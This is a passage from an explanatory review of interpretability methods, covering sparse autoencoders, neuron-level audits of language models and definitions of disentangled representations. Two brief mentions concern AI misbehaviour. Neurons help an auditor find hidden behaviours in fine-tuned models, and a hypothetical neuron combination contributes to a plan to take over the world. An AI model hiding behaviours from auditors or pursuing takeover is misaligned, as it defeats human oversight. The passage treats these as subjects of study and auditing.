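Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on the final layer of DINOv2, a large vision model. On a measure of similarity among the images that most activate a unit, DUNE's subunits scored 64.9, compared with 36.2 for the original neurons and 56.9 for the best sparse autoencoder, the type of method described below. On a measure that covers the full range of activations, DUNE's lead was much smaller, at 34.1 against 33.0. They also used subunits to remove an object, such as a cake, from automatic captions. At several rates of removal, changing subunits left more of the other objects in the captions than changing the original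 neurons or the autoencoders' features.

The exact sum shows that DUNE doesn't change what the network computes, but not that the subunits are real parts of the computation. Splitting the weights at random would give an equally exact sum. The evidence for the subunits is their coherence and the captions. The rest of the network still receives only the sum, so a later layer can't distinguish a cat from a car any better than before from this neuron alone.

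### Sparse autoencoders

Starting from single neurons has another limitation. A feature may be spread so thinly over a layer that it never shows up among the strongest inputs of any neuron. A sparse autoencoder looks for features in the whole layer at once. It is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a weighted sum of m directions, where m is usually larger than the number of neurons:

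fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The first equation, the encoder, calculates how active each learned feature is. The list wᵢ holds the feature's input weights, b is a constant that it subtracts from the activations, and cᵢ sets how much evidence the feature needs. The ReLU turns weak or negative evidence into zero. In the second equation, the decoder, dᵢ is the feature's direction in the layer's activation space, with length 1, and x′ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

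L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total feature activation, and λ sets its weight. Without the length limit on dᵢ, training could almost eliminate the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

The penalty is necessary because, when a layer has more features than neurons, many sets of feature activations can produce the same neuron activations. For example, two neurons can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Feature activations of 1, 1 and 0 produce the point (0.5, 0.87), but so do 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The first set sums to 2 and the second to 3.5, so the penalty selects the first. This is correct only if few features are active at once, because the autoencoder would leave out the third feature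 even if the network had used all three.

The penalty also shrinks the activations it keeps. For a single feature with a true strength of 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss (1 − f)² + 0.2f is lowest at f = 0.9. With the same λ, the activation of a feature with a true strength below 0.1 becomes zero.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration of this approach. The team had first tried to train language models whose neurons were sparse enough to rule out superposition, but the neurons still responded to several concepts. A small calculation shows why. Suppose there are four equally likely kinds of text, each followed by a different word, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for the first kind only, the model predicts that kind's word correctly and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3,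 or 0.82. If it is on for the first two kinds, the model always guesses between two words and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training favors the mixed neuron even without superposition.

They then trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation samples from a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. The autoencoder they studied most had 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were never active in 100 million samples and 292 were almost never active. The researchers left both groups out of their evaluation.

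One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations and judged whether a single explanation fitted both the examples and the words that the unit made more likely. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues considered a unit scoring above 8 quite interpretable. The test was small, with one rater and 162 units, but it avoided the common mistake of showing only the examples that activate a unit most strongly.

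The method found a feature for Arabic script that someone examining only the neurons would have missed. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction gave noticeable weight to 27 neurons. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 per cent of those on which its activation was above 5. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at a high value, the model produced Arabic.

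These results are now historical and do not describe current models. They come from a single tiny layer of 512 neurons, and the reconstruction was incomplete. Replacing the layer's activations with the 4,096-feature autoencoder's reconstruction worsened prediction by 21 per cent as much as deleting the layer would have. An autoencoder with 131,072 features reduced this to 5.5 per cent.

### How far learned features are monosemantic

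The larger autoencoders raised the question of how many features there are. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, the encoding that made "pr" hard to recognise. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 many more. This is called feature splitting, and because of it, what counts as one feature depends partly on the autoencoder's size. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the network has a fixed set of very specific features, many of them similar, and that a small autoencoder covers each family with a single broader feature. On that view, the three base64 features divide the original one into narrower parts. The directions of related features do lie close together, as this account predicts. But it gives no size at which to stop splitting features, which anyone counting a network's concepts would need.

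Absorption is a more serious problem, because a feature with a clear label can fail to activate where the label applies. The penalty on total activation causes this. Suppose the network represents "animal" and "dog" along two directions at right angles, and text about a dog activates both with a strength of 1. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction has a total activation of 2 on that text. If the "dog" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the same point alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, which reduces the penalty. The "animal" feature then activates for every animal except dogs.

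David Chanin and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They found features that seemed to detect the first letter of a word but were inactive on some words with that letter, because features for those particular words were active instead. A list of a feature's strongest examples won't reveal these gaps. The Arabic feature also missed the prefix "al-" in several places where another Arabic feature was active. Defenders can argue that the features still cover the concept as a group, which makes the group, rather than the single feature, the unit of meaning.

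It is hard to say how monosemantic the average feature is, because every score depends on something outside the network. The score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) is much like the clarity score in SemanticLens but gives more weight to stronger activations. Both rely on a separate model to measure similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) criticises this dependence and proposes a score that compares the sets of features active on each input. Such a score needs no separate model, but it is a poor measure if the autoencoder's own features are poor.

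*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compares the distributions of each unit's activations across the classes of a labelled text dataset, such as the topics of news articles. Its separability score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Replacing the language model Gemma-2-2B's own units with 65,000 learned features raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.709 on news topics and from 0.322 to 0.446 on emotions. Of the units most active for four parts of speech, about 18 per cent were still shared by all four in a 16,000-feature autoencoder, compared with about 38 per cent in the model itself.

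Three details make the gain less impressive. The model's own units were components of its hidden state, not neurons in an MLP block, so they had no activation function to favour their axes. A unit that is active for only one class automatically scores 1, and this will often be true of features that are rarely active. A feature that mixes tennis with horse racing would also get a perfect score, because both belong to the class "sport".

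The same researchers tried to remove one concept from a model while leaving the others intact. When they weakened each activation in proportion to how typical it was of the concept, learned features worked better than the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they completely switched off the most relevant features or units, learned features worked better in only 19 of 40. The first result is good evidence that the features are useful for control, but the second counts against the claim that they are monosemantic, since switching off a feature that carries one concept shouldn't affect other concepts.

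Even networks that have learned nothing can appear to have readable features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. Common quality measures, including automatic scores for how well an explanation predicts a feature's activations, gave broadly similar results for these models and for trained ones.

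Bricken and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2023 by shuffling their model's weights. The autoencoder then mostly found features for single words or pieces of words, and the researchers couldn't make sense of the others. A random network still passes on which word it has received, so a feature for the word "file" is easy to explain even though the network has learned nothing about files. The scores are partly at fault, because trivial features can score as well as interesting ones. Bricken and colleagues also stress that their autoencoder had no information about how later parts of the model use a feature. If a feature for Arabic makes Arabic words more likely, that effect is evidence about the model, and the input text alone can't explain it. They found a very similar Arabic feature in a second model trained from different random weights, with a correlation of 0.91.

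Interpretable features may still be less useful than simpler tools. *AxBench* (Zhengxuan Wu et al., 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts in Gemma models and for steering the models' output towards them. Autoencoders were not competitive at either task, and asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer. The difference in means was among the best methods for detection. It is the average activation over examples with the concept minus the average over examples without it. In case B, the red figures average (1.06, −0.35) and the blue ones (0.35, 0.35), so the difference is (0.71, −0.71), which lies exactly along the direction for colour.

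Autoencoders are useful for exploration because they can suggest concepts nobody was looking for, whereas the difference in means needs labelled examples. This is the usual argument for autoencoders, but they seem needlessly indirect for someone who already knows which concept matters and has examples of it.

### Whether splitting a feature improves prediction

All of these scores depend on a person, a label or another model to decide whether two inputs belong together. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether splitting a feature improves the network's predictions. An observer might see black and brown as one concept, "dark", but if the network treats them as separate, splitting them should improve its predictions.

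They worked with QPM, an image classifier designed to be interpretable. It scores each class by summing at most five features from a small shared set. If one feature responds to both gulls' wings and headlights, a picture of a gull also raises the scores of some cars. This rarely changes the top prediction, but it affects conformal prediction, in which the classifier outputs a set of labels guaranteed to include the right one at a chosen rate. Raising the scores of unlikely classes makes these sets larger.

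For each feature, MonoQPM takes the images on which the feature is active and records which neurons in earlier layers are also active. It groups the images by these patterns, using a statistical criterion to choose the number of groups, and links each class to the groups that contain its images. Features split into an average of 2.58 concepts on a dataset of 200 bird species and 4.93 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For a guarantee of 88 per cent on ImageNet, the label sets shrank to 66 per cent of their original size. The model's average loss hardly changed. In a mixture of bird and car photographs, the method separated birds from cars in every feature without being given that distinction.

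This is good evidence that the classifier's features combine things better kept apart, and it doesn't require names for them. It is weaker evidence that MonoQPM finds the right concepts, because a crude alternative that only grouped similar classes shrank the sets for birds almost as much, although it slightly worsened the loss. MonoQPM also decides which of a feature's concepts is present partly by checking which of the feature's classes has the highest score, so the classifier's own best guess helps decide which rival classes lose support. Norrenbrock and colleagues showed that MonoQPM improved both of their measures of set size, which simply making the classifier more or less confident couldn't do. Splitting each feature's classes at random, under the same rule, would be a useful further control.

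They also say that QPM's design rules out superposition in its final features, so any mixing must have another cause. That depends on what one counts, since the 50 features in the model for birds and cars carried about 130 concepts, more concepts than dimensions. The gains also varied with the architecture. With a Swin transformer in place of a ResNet, one measure of set size improved, but the other measure and the loss became slightly worse.

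## Whether neurons can be read without decomposition

Decomposition requires training a second model, the autoencoder. Its reconstruction leaves part of the network's activations unexplained, and its features can split or absorb one another. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire, Anthropic and the research lab Transluce went back to the neurons of language models and argued that much of this effort may be unnecessary. They offer quite different kinds of evidence, only some of which concerns whether a neuron has one meaning.

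### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is the small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour. Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of autoencoder features. The main task was choosing between singular and plural verbs. Some examples were as short as "The parents", while others put a second noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete".

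Let m be the gap between the network's scores for the right and the wrong verb. Faithfulness is the share of this gap that survives when only the circuit works normally and every other unit stays at its average value:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m with all units − m with no units)

Completeness is the same fraction measured with the circuit's units held at their averages and everything else working normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If m is 5 in the full network, 1 with every unit held at its average, 4.8 with only the circuit working normally and 1.2 with only the rest of the network working normally, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

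Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by treating the outputs of an MLP block as its neurons. If one neuron encodes that the subject is plural, its output vector spreads that information over thousands of outputs, and a circuit made of outputs has to include many of them. This would explain why circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller.

Arora and colleagues also changed how they ranked the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit step by step from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and averages the effect on m. With this ranking, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features. A newer method, RelP, replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result for the current input. The score for a unit is then

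score = (v − v′) × the rate at which m changes with v

where v is its activation after "The parents", for example, and v′ its activation after "The parent". Gated neurons need a correction. With a gate value of 3 and an input value of 2, the activation is 5.7. Once the Swish function is linear, multiplying each of the two values by its rate of change credits the gate with 5.7 and the input value with another 5.7, so RelP halves both. The researchers used these approximations only for the ranking and tested the circuits on the original network.

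A circuit on the order of 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave near-perfect scores on both measures. The model has 458,752 neurons. Arora and colleagues count a neuron at two different words as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Circuits made of autoencoder features were about as small. The result also held when the ranking used single sentences instead of matched pairs, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported it.

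The comparison covers particular autoencoders, and better ones might produce smaller circuits. More importantly, the test measures only the neurons' effect on a verb, so a small circuit can consist entirely of polysemantic neurons. A second experiment comes closer to testing what neurons represent. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first work out that the state is Texas. For such questions, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

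### The audits of Qwen3-32B and GPT-2 XL

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3. He also examined a few small samples more closely, considering only strong activations, and judged that about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

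On these figures, between 80 and 90 per cent of neurons have two clear poles, depending on how often unclear poles come in pairs. Even a neuron with two clear poles can have an unrelated function at each, so the figures don't show that 90 per cent of neurons have one meaning. The allowance for offshoots also matters, because recursive generalization can take a neuron some distance from its original meaning. Cammarata says the number depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one views as "one thing". He included it because early readers of the essay wanted at least a rough figure.

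He also returned to GPT-2 XL, whose neurons he and his colleagues at OpenAI had explained with GPT-4 in 2023. They had found about 1.7 per cent of its neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that, with modern AI tools, he now reckons about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is in judging whether a neuron has one main meaning.

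The 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable, as thezvi points out, though commentators often put them side by side.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | neuron | neuron | neuron pole |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | Cammarata with modern AI tools | Cammarata and colleagues with modern AI tools |
| Standard | the explanation predicts activations | one main meaning | one main job, with small related offshoots |
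| Share that passed | about 1.7% | about 70% of 500 | about 90% |

The middle column is the useful one because it covers a single network, GPT-2 XL, which hasn't changed since 2023. The rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must therefore come from better explanations, an easier standard or both. The difference in units matters little here because GPT-2 XL's neurons have no gates and their activations never fall far below zero, so each neuron has only one pole in practice.

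The standard changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 an explanation had to predict the neuron's activation on each token, so a correct but vague one could fail. The 2026 standard instead requires a judgement that the activations share one main meaning. To find out how much of the rise comes from better explanations, one could apply the 2023 test to the new descriptions of the 500 neurons, and the 2026 standard to the old explanations of the same neurons.

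### Modes and what descriptions predict

The technical companion to the essay, which Tigges and colleagues published on 10 November 2026, relies less on judgements of this kind. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLP blocks. They asked whether its neurons had sparse effects, and whether short descriptions could cover what the neurons do and predict their activations.

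To test sparsity, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert blocks' neuron activations each time the model ran, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. At that rate, a loss of 2, measured in natural logarithms, would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall by about 6 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its extreme activations, which they place above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd. The average loss can still hide serious damage to rare abilities. Part of the study concerns restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, so some weak activations probably matter more than the average suggests.

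For each strong activation, they then traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used the result. They identified the neuron's function in each of these small circuits and grouped the circuits by function, with each group defined as a mode. Under this definition, the cat faces and car fronts that activate neuron 4e:55 would belong to one mode if the same edge detectors drove it in both cases and later neurons used its output in the same way. PURE had also grouped inputs by what drove a neuron, but it left out the later neurons.

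The majority of neurons had either a single mode or one mode with by far the largest causal effect, and the rest had a few. "Majority" is a more modest claim than 90 per cent, though the two studies examined different models by different criteria. One neuron for "Colorado" has a rare second mode for "tornado". The words end in the same three letters, and Colorado has tornadoes, so it would be easy to invent a common theme after the fact. The mode analysis avoids this by recording two functions, but a summary of only the dominant mode would omit the second.

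A low number of modes could come from the grouping method rather than the neurons, so Tigges and colleagues also applied the analysis to a baseline of random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. If neurons are natural units, a random direction should mix the functions of many neurons and be harder to describe. If random directions had equally few and equally clear modes, the count would not be evidence for neurons as natural units. The rotation experiment on AlexNet relies on the same reasoning, and neither comparison can show that neurons are clearer than the directions an autoencoder learns.

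For the prediction tests, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description in ordinary language. A second model, the judge, then received the description.

In the detection test, the judge had to say whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and it was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is fairly easy, because a random passage will seldom mention Colorado or anything near it. Passages about other American states would be a harder test of the Colorado description. The 95 per cent figure also doesn't measure how often the judge would be right when it flags a passage in ordinary text. Suppose the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of passages of either kind, and the neuron activates strongly in one passage out of 1,000. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995.

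The simulation test was more demanding. The judge predicted the neuron's activation on each token in the high range, and the researchers measured how much these predicted activations repaired the damage caused by switching the neuron off. They repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. If only 80 per cent of the total damage were repairable, for example, that would be about 58 per cent of the total. Unlike a correlation, this measure weights each error by how much it harms the model's predictions.

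Finally, the descriptions could be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions are therefore unlikely to capture only accidental properties of the passages they were based on. But this test would not reveal whether a neuron also responds to something its description omits, because the text is written only to fit the description.

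### What a neuron adds to the output

In work published on 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic interpreted neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens. They checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" for both the password-cracking program and the Gospel author. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. Reading the neuron's output vector, w, would also be misleading, because the opposite vector, −w, represents "John". When the gate is open, the neuron's activation is always negative, so an activation of −4 adds −4w, which is four times the vector for "John".

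If the neuron's real function is to promote the name "John", it should also activate on "Lennon's first name was". It should activate much less on a question about the author of the second Gospel, since the answer is Mark.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron could still promote one concept with its positive pole and an unrelated one with its negative pole, but it would never contribute both at once because its activation has only one sign at a time. The 1 per cent is a share of cases, not of neurons. If 10,000 neurons contributed noticeably to one prediction, 1 per cent would still be 100 mixed contributions.

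Reading a neuron from the words it promotes may also miss contributions that have no obvious word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports that models have a limited set of representations that they can put into words, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Neurons that serve the automatic processing could be harder to read this way.

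Shone and Dunlap address two other reasons for abandoning neurons. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, although representations had seemed to change so much from layer to layer that a description from one would be useless in the next. The other reason was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, which fits the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that changing one neuron of GPT-2 XL was never enough. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so needing to change many of them doesn't make them unreadable.

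*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether such readings are useful. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training anything on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. If the descriptions had been mostly wrong, neurons chosen with their help should have done badly.

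### Human judgements of neurons and dictionary features

None of these results shows that neurons are easier for people to read than learned features. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared the two in three online experiments with 481 participants and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The learned features came from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. They counted a set of units as more interpretable if people could reliably recognise a common visual pattern in the images that activated a unit most, and then recognise it in new images.

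Dictionary features did better than neurons in all three experiments, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. Colin and colleagues found ResNet50 the more interpretable of the two networks only when they compared dictionary features, because ResNet50's neurons were less well aligned with its features.

This experiment is the strongest evidence against a general return to neurons, because it compares them directly with learned features and relies on people who had to apply the pattern to new images. It doesn't contradict the studies of language models, since a neuron can have a readable meaning and still be harder to read than a learned feature. Both networks are old image classifiers, and Cammarata expects deep layers in older architectures to be messy, which would account for at least part of the growth in the features' advantage with depth. The test also favours patterns that people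 notice quickly. Researchers looked at the top images for neuron 4e:55 for years before Cammarata proposed the V shape, so the neuron would probably have scored poorly with untrained participants even if he is right. Repeating the experiment on his retrained InceptionV1 would show whether the advantage of dictionary features holds in a network that he considers clean.

### Nanda's objections

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also complained that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, which is directly relevant to the 90 per cent figure.

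Cammarata already concedes in his essay that the percentage depends on the definition. He argues that little in interpretability depends on this and that the important question is why things share a neuron. This is a fair answer for someone who wants to know how networks learn, but it weakens the 90 per cent as a headline figure, because a looser definition would raise it without making any neuron easier to understand. Tigges and colleagues give a better answer by asking how much a description predicts. A loose label such as "things to do with travel" would do badly in the simulation test, however many examples it covered. Their results don't show that the 90 per cent is right, but they make the dispute over what counts as "one thing" less important.

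Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it activates together with a neuron for socks. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion possible pairs of neurons, and far more combinations of three or more, so nobody can check them one at a time.

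Cammarata answers, in passages that thezvi quotes, that understanding some parts of a network makes the rest easier to understand, just as each solved entry in a crossword limits the possibilities for the others. He suggests that mapping the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most. If someone labelled a neuron "socks" and later found that it drives neurons for planning, the mismatch would show that the label was incomplete. This is a good way to catch errors, but it works only where someone has mapped the neighbouring neurons, and Cammarata calls the most optimistic version of his argument highly speculative.

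The existing tests can't settle the matter because they mostly measure typical behaviour. If switching off weak activations destroyed an ability that the model uses on one token in a million, and the loss on that token rose by 10, the average loss would rise by only 0.00001. A rare mode that has little effect on most texts could go undetected in the same way.

Nanda's objection is not a reason to go back to autoencoders, because learned features can also combine in unexpected ways, and something can go unnoticed in the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Neurons leave no such remainder, because together they make up the MLP layer exactly. But a complete list of neurons still isn't a complete explanation, since the descriptions can miss weak activations and rare modes, and the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also do part of the computation.

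## What a disentangled representation is and what can be learned without labels

Neuron audits and sparse autoencoders start from a network trained for another purpose. Researchers who work on disentangled representations usually train a new network instead, so that separate properties of the data end up in separate units, ideally without anyone having to label those properties. In the example of shape and colour, case A is the goal because each neuron carries one property. Whether case B, where both neurons are mixed, counts as a failure depends on the definition of disentanglement.

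### One factor per unit

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2013), in *Representation Learning*, described the goal as separating the factors of variation behind the data. They observed that these factors tend to change independently, and that only a few change from one moment to the next. They distinguished disentangling from invariance. An invariant feature for recognising birds ignores the angle of the sun, whereas a disentangled representation keeps the angle but stores it separately from the species. They recommended separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as practical.

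Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, credit Bengio and his colleagues with the most common definition of a disentangled representation, in which a change in one unit corresponds to a change in one factor and the unit is relatively unaffected by the other factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, reverse this, so that a change in one factor should change only one element of the representation. If two units both carry hue and nothing else, they meet the first definition but not the second, because a change of hue alters both units.

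Yoshua Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) is less strict. It describes a representation as disentangled if a simple transformation, such as a linear one, can extract what a later task needs, ideally from only a few elements. In case B, a weighted sum recovers the colour exactly, but the sum needs both of the layer's neurons.

### One part for each kind of change

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement through changes to the world. Its example is a single object on a grid. The object can move left, right, up or down, and its colour can move around a circle of hues. If it steps off one edge of the grid, it reappears at the opposite edge. These changes form what mathematicians call a group, because they can be combined and undone. The group splits into three subgroups: horizontal moves, vertical moves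 and changes of hue.

Let f(w) be the representation of a state of the world w, and let g be a change. The representation is disentangled if it meets two conditions:

1. Every change to the world has a counterpart in the representation, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w). Changing the world and then representing it gives the same result as representing it first and then changing the representation.
2. The representation divides into parts, one for each subgroup, and the changes in a subgroup affect only their own part.

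A part can have any number of dimensions and doesn't have to align with the units. The two definitions differ most in this respect.

A single unit that stores hue as an angle, for example, has to jump from 359 to 0 degrees, although these hues look almost the same. Two units that store the cosine and sine of the angle avoid the jump. When the hue changes from 60 to 90 degrees, their values change from (0.5, 0.87) to (0, 1). Because both units change, they break the rule that one factor should affect one unit, but together they form a valid part for hue under the symmetry definition.

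The other difference appears when the factors are horizontal position x and vertical position y. Leaving the edges aside, one unit could store (x + y)/√2 and another (x − y)/√2, so that each unit mixes the two factors. Horizontal moves would then shift the representation along one diagonal and vertical moves along the other, so each factor would still have its own part of the representation. Case B is disentangled under the symmetry definition for the same reason, even though neither neuron has a name, because the definition requires separate directions but not separate neurons.

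A representation fails this test if changing one property also changes the part that stores another. Suppose one unit stores an object's hue, and another stores its position x if the object is blue and −x if it is red. Changing the colour from blue to red then also changes the position unit, and no choice of directions separates colour from position.

The symmetry definition also rules out some separations that seem natural. Turning an object 90 degrees around one axis and then 90 degrees around another gives a different result if the order is reversed. The representation therefore needs a single part for rotation instead of one for each axis, though that part can still be separate from the part for colour.

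The main weakness of the symmetry-based definition is that a group can split in more than one way. A circle of six hues splits into jumps to the opposite hue and turns of 120 degrees, although people would normally treat hue as one factor. (The paper's example, a cycle of four steps, doesn't split like this.) Some groups also split into parts that mix colour and position. Higgins and colleagues assume that the structure of the world makes one split natural, and suggest that an agent could find it by acting and observing what changes. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary. The definition with one factor per unit has a similar gap, because someone has to decide what the factors are.

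### Variational autoencoders and β-VAE

Most attempts to learn a disentangled representation without labels use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Like a sparse autoencoder, it has an encoder and a decoder and learns to reconstruct its input. But it usually works directly on data such as images, and it passes each image through a small number of latent variables, or latents. It also adds noise:

1. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
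2. The VAE draws a random value z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution.
3. The decoder reconstructs the image from these values.

Higgins et al. (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, added an adjustable weight, β, to the usual training objective. For an image x, β-VAE maximises

L = E[log p(x | z)] − β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction. It is the log of the probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over the noise. In the second term, q(z | x) is the distribution of the latents for this image, and p(z) is a fixed distribution called the prior, normally a standard normal for each latent, independent of the others. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. For each latent it equals

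½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If the encoder gives a latent a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image, the penalty is zero, but the latent contains only noise. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 3.8 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The VAE is therefore penalized for any information it passes to the decoder, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, the model is an ordinary VAE. Higher values usually separate the factors better but make the reconstructions worse.

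Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, compared an ordinary VAE with a β-VAE on images of a blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latents, while the β-VAE, with β = 150, used two.

A large penalty on information explains why the VAE uses few latents, but not why a latent should match a single factor. Burgess and colleagues suggest that this happens because the encoder can only add noise to each latent separately. Suppose the decoder needs the shape to within a standard deviation of 0.1 and the colour only to within 0.5, and each latent has a total variance of 1. A latent whose noise has standard deviation σ then carries −ln σ nats of information on average. With one latent for each property, as in case A, the total is 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0 nats. With mixed latents, as in case B,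 the noise in both latents affects the shape, so both need a standard deviation of about 0.1 and the total rises to 4.6 nats. Because training penalises information, it should favour case A.

This argument works only if the properties need different amounts of precision, because otherwise both cases require the same capacity. To measure how much capacity each factor received, Burgess and colleagues gave a model the true factors of simple white shapes and gradually raised the allowed information from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats the model encoded only position, then it added size, and later shape and orientation. Horizontal and vertical position always received equal shares in the early stage, so differences in precision can't explain their separation.

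### Total correlation, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

Two research groups found that β-VAE penalises more than it needs to. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split its penalty, averaged over the dataset, into three terms:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_d)) + sum of KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)) over all latents j

Here q(z) is the distribution of the latents over the whole dataset, and d is their number.

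- The mutual information, I(x; z), is the amount of information the latents carry about which image the encoder received.
- The total correlation compares q(z) with what it would be if the latents were independent. It is zero only if they are.
- The per-dimension term measures how far each latent's own distribution is from the prior.

*Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives a formula for the total correlation of normal distributions. For two latents with correlation ρ, it reduces to −½ ln(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.51 nats.

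Total correlation can also distinguish case A from case B. If the four images of circles and squares are equally common, the two neurons in case A are independent, so their total correlation is zero. In case B, the second neuron is always 0 when the first is 1.41, so the neurons depend on each other even though they are uncorrelated. Their total correlation is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

The aim is to reduce this dependence without losing information about the image. Raising β penalises all three terms, including the mutual information, which the decoder needs. FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih introduced, and β-TCVAE, from Chen and colleagues, increase only the weight on the total correlation:

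| Method | Mutual information | Total correlation | Per-dimension term |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |

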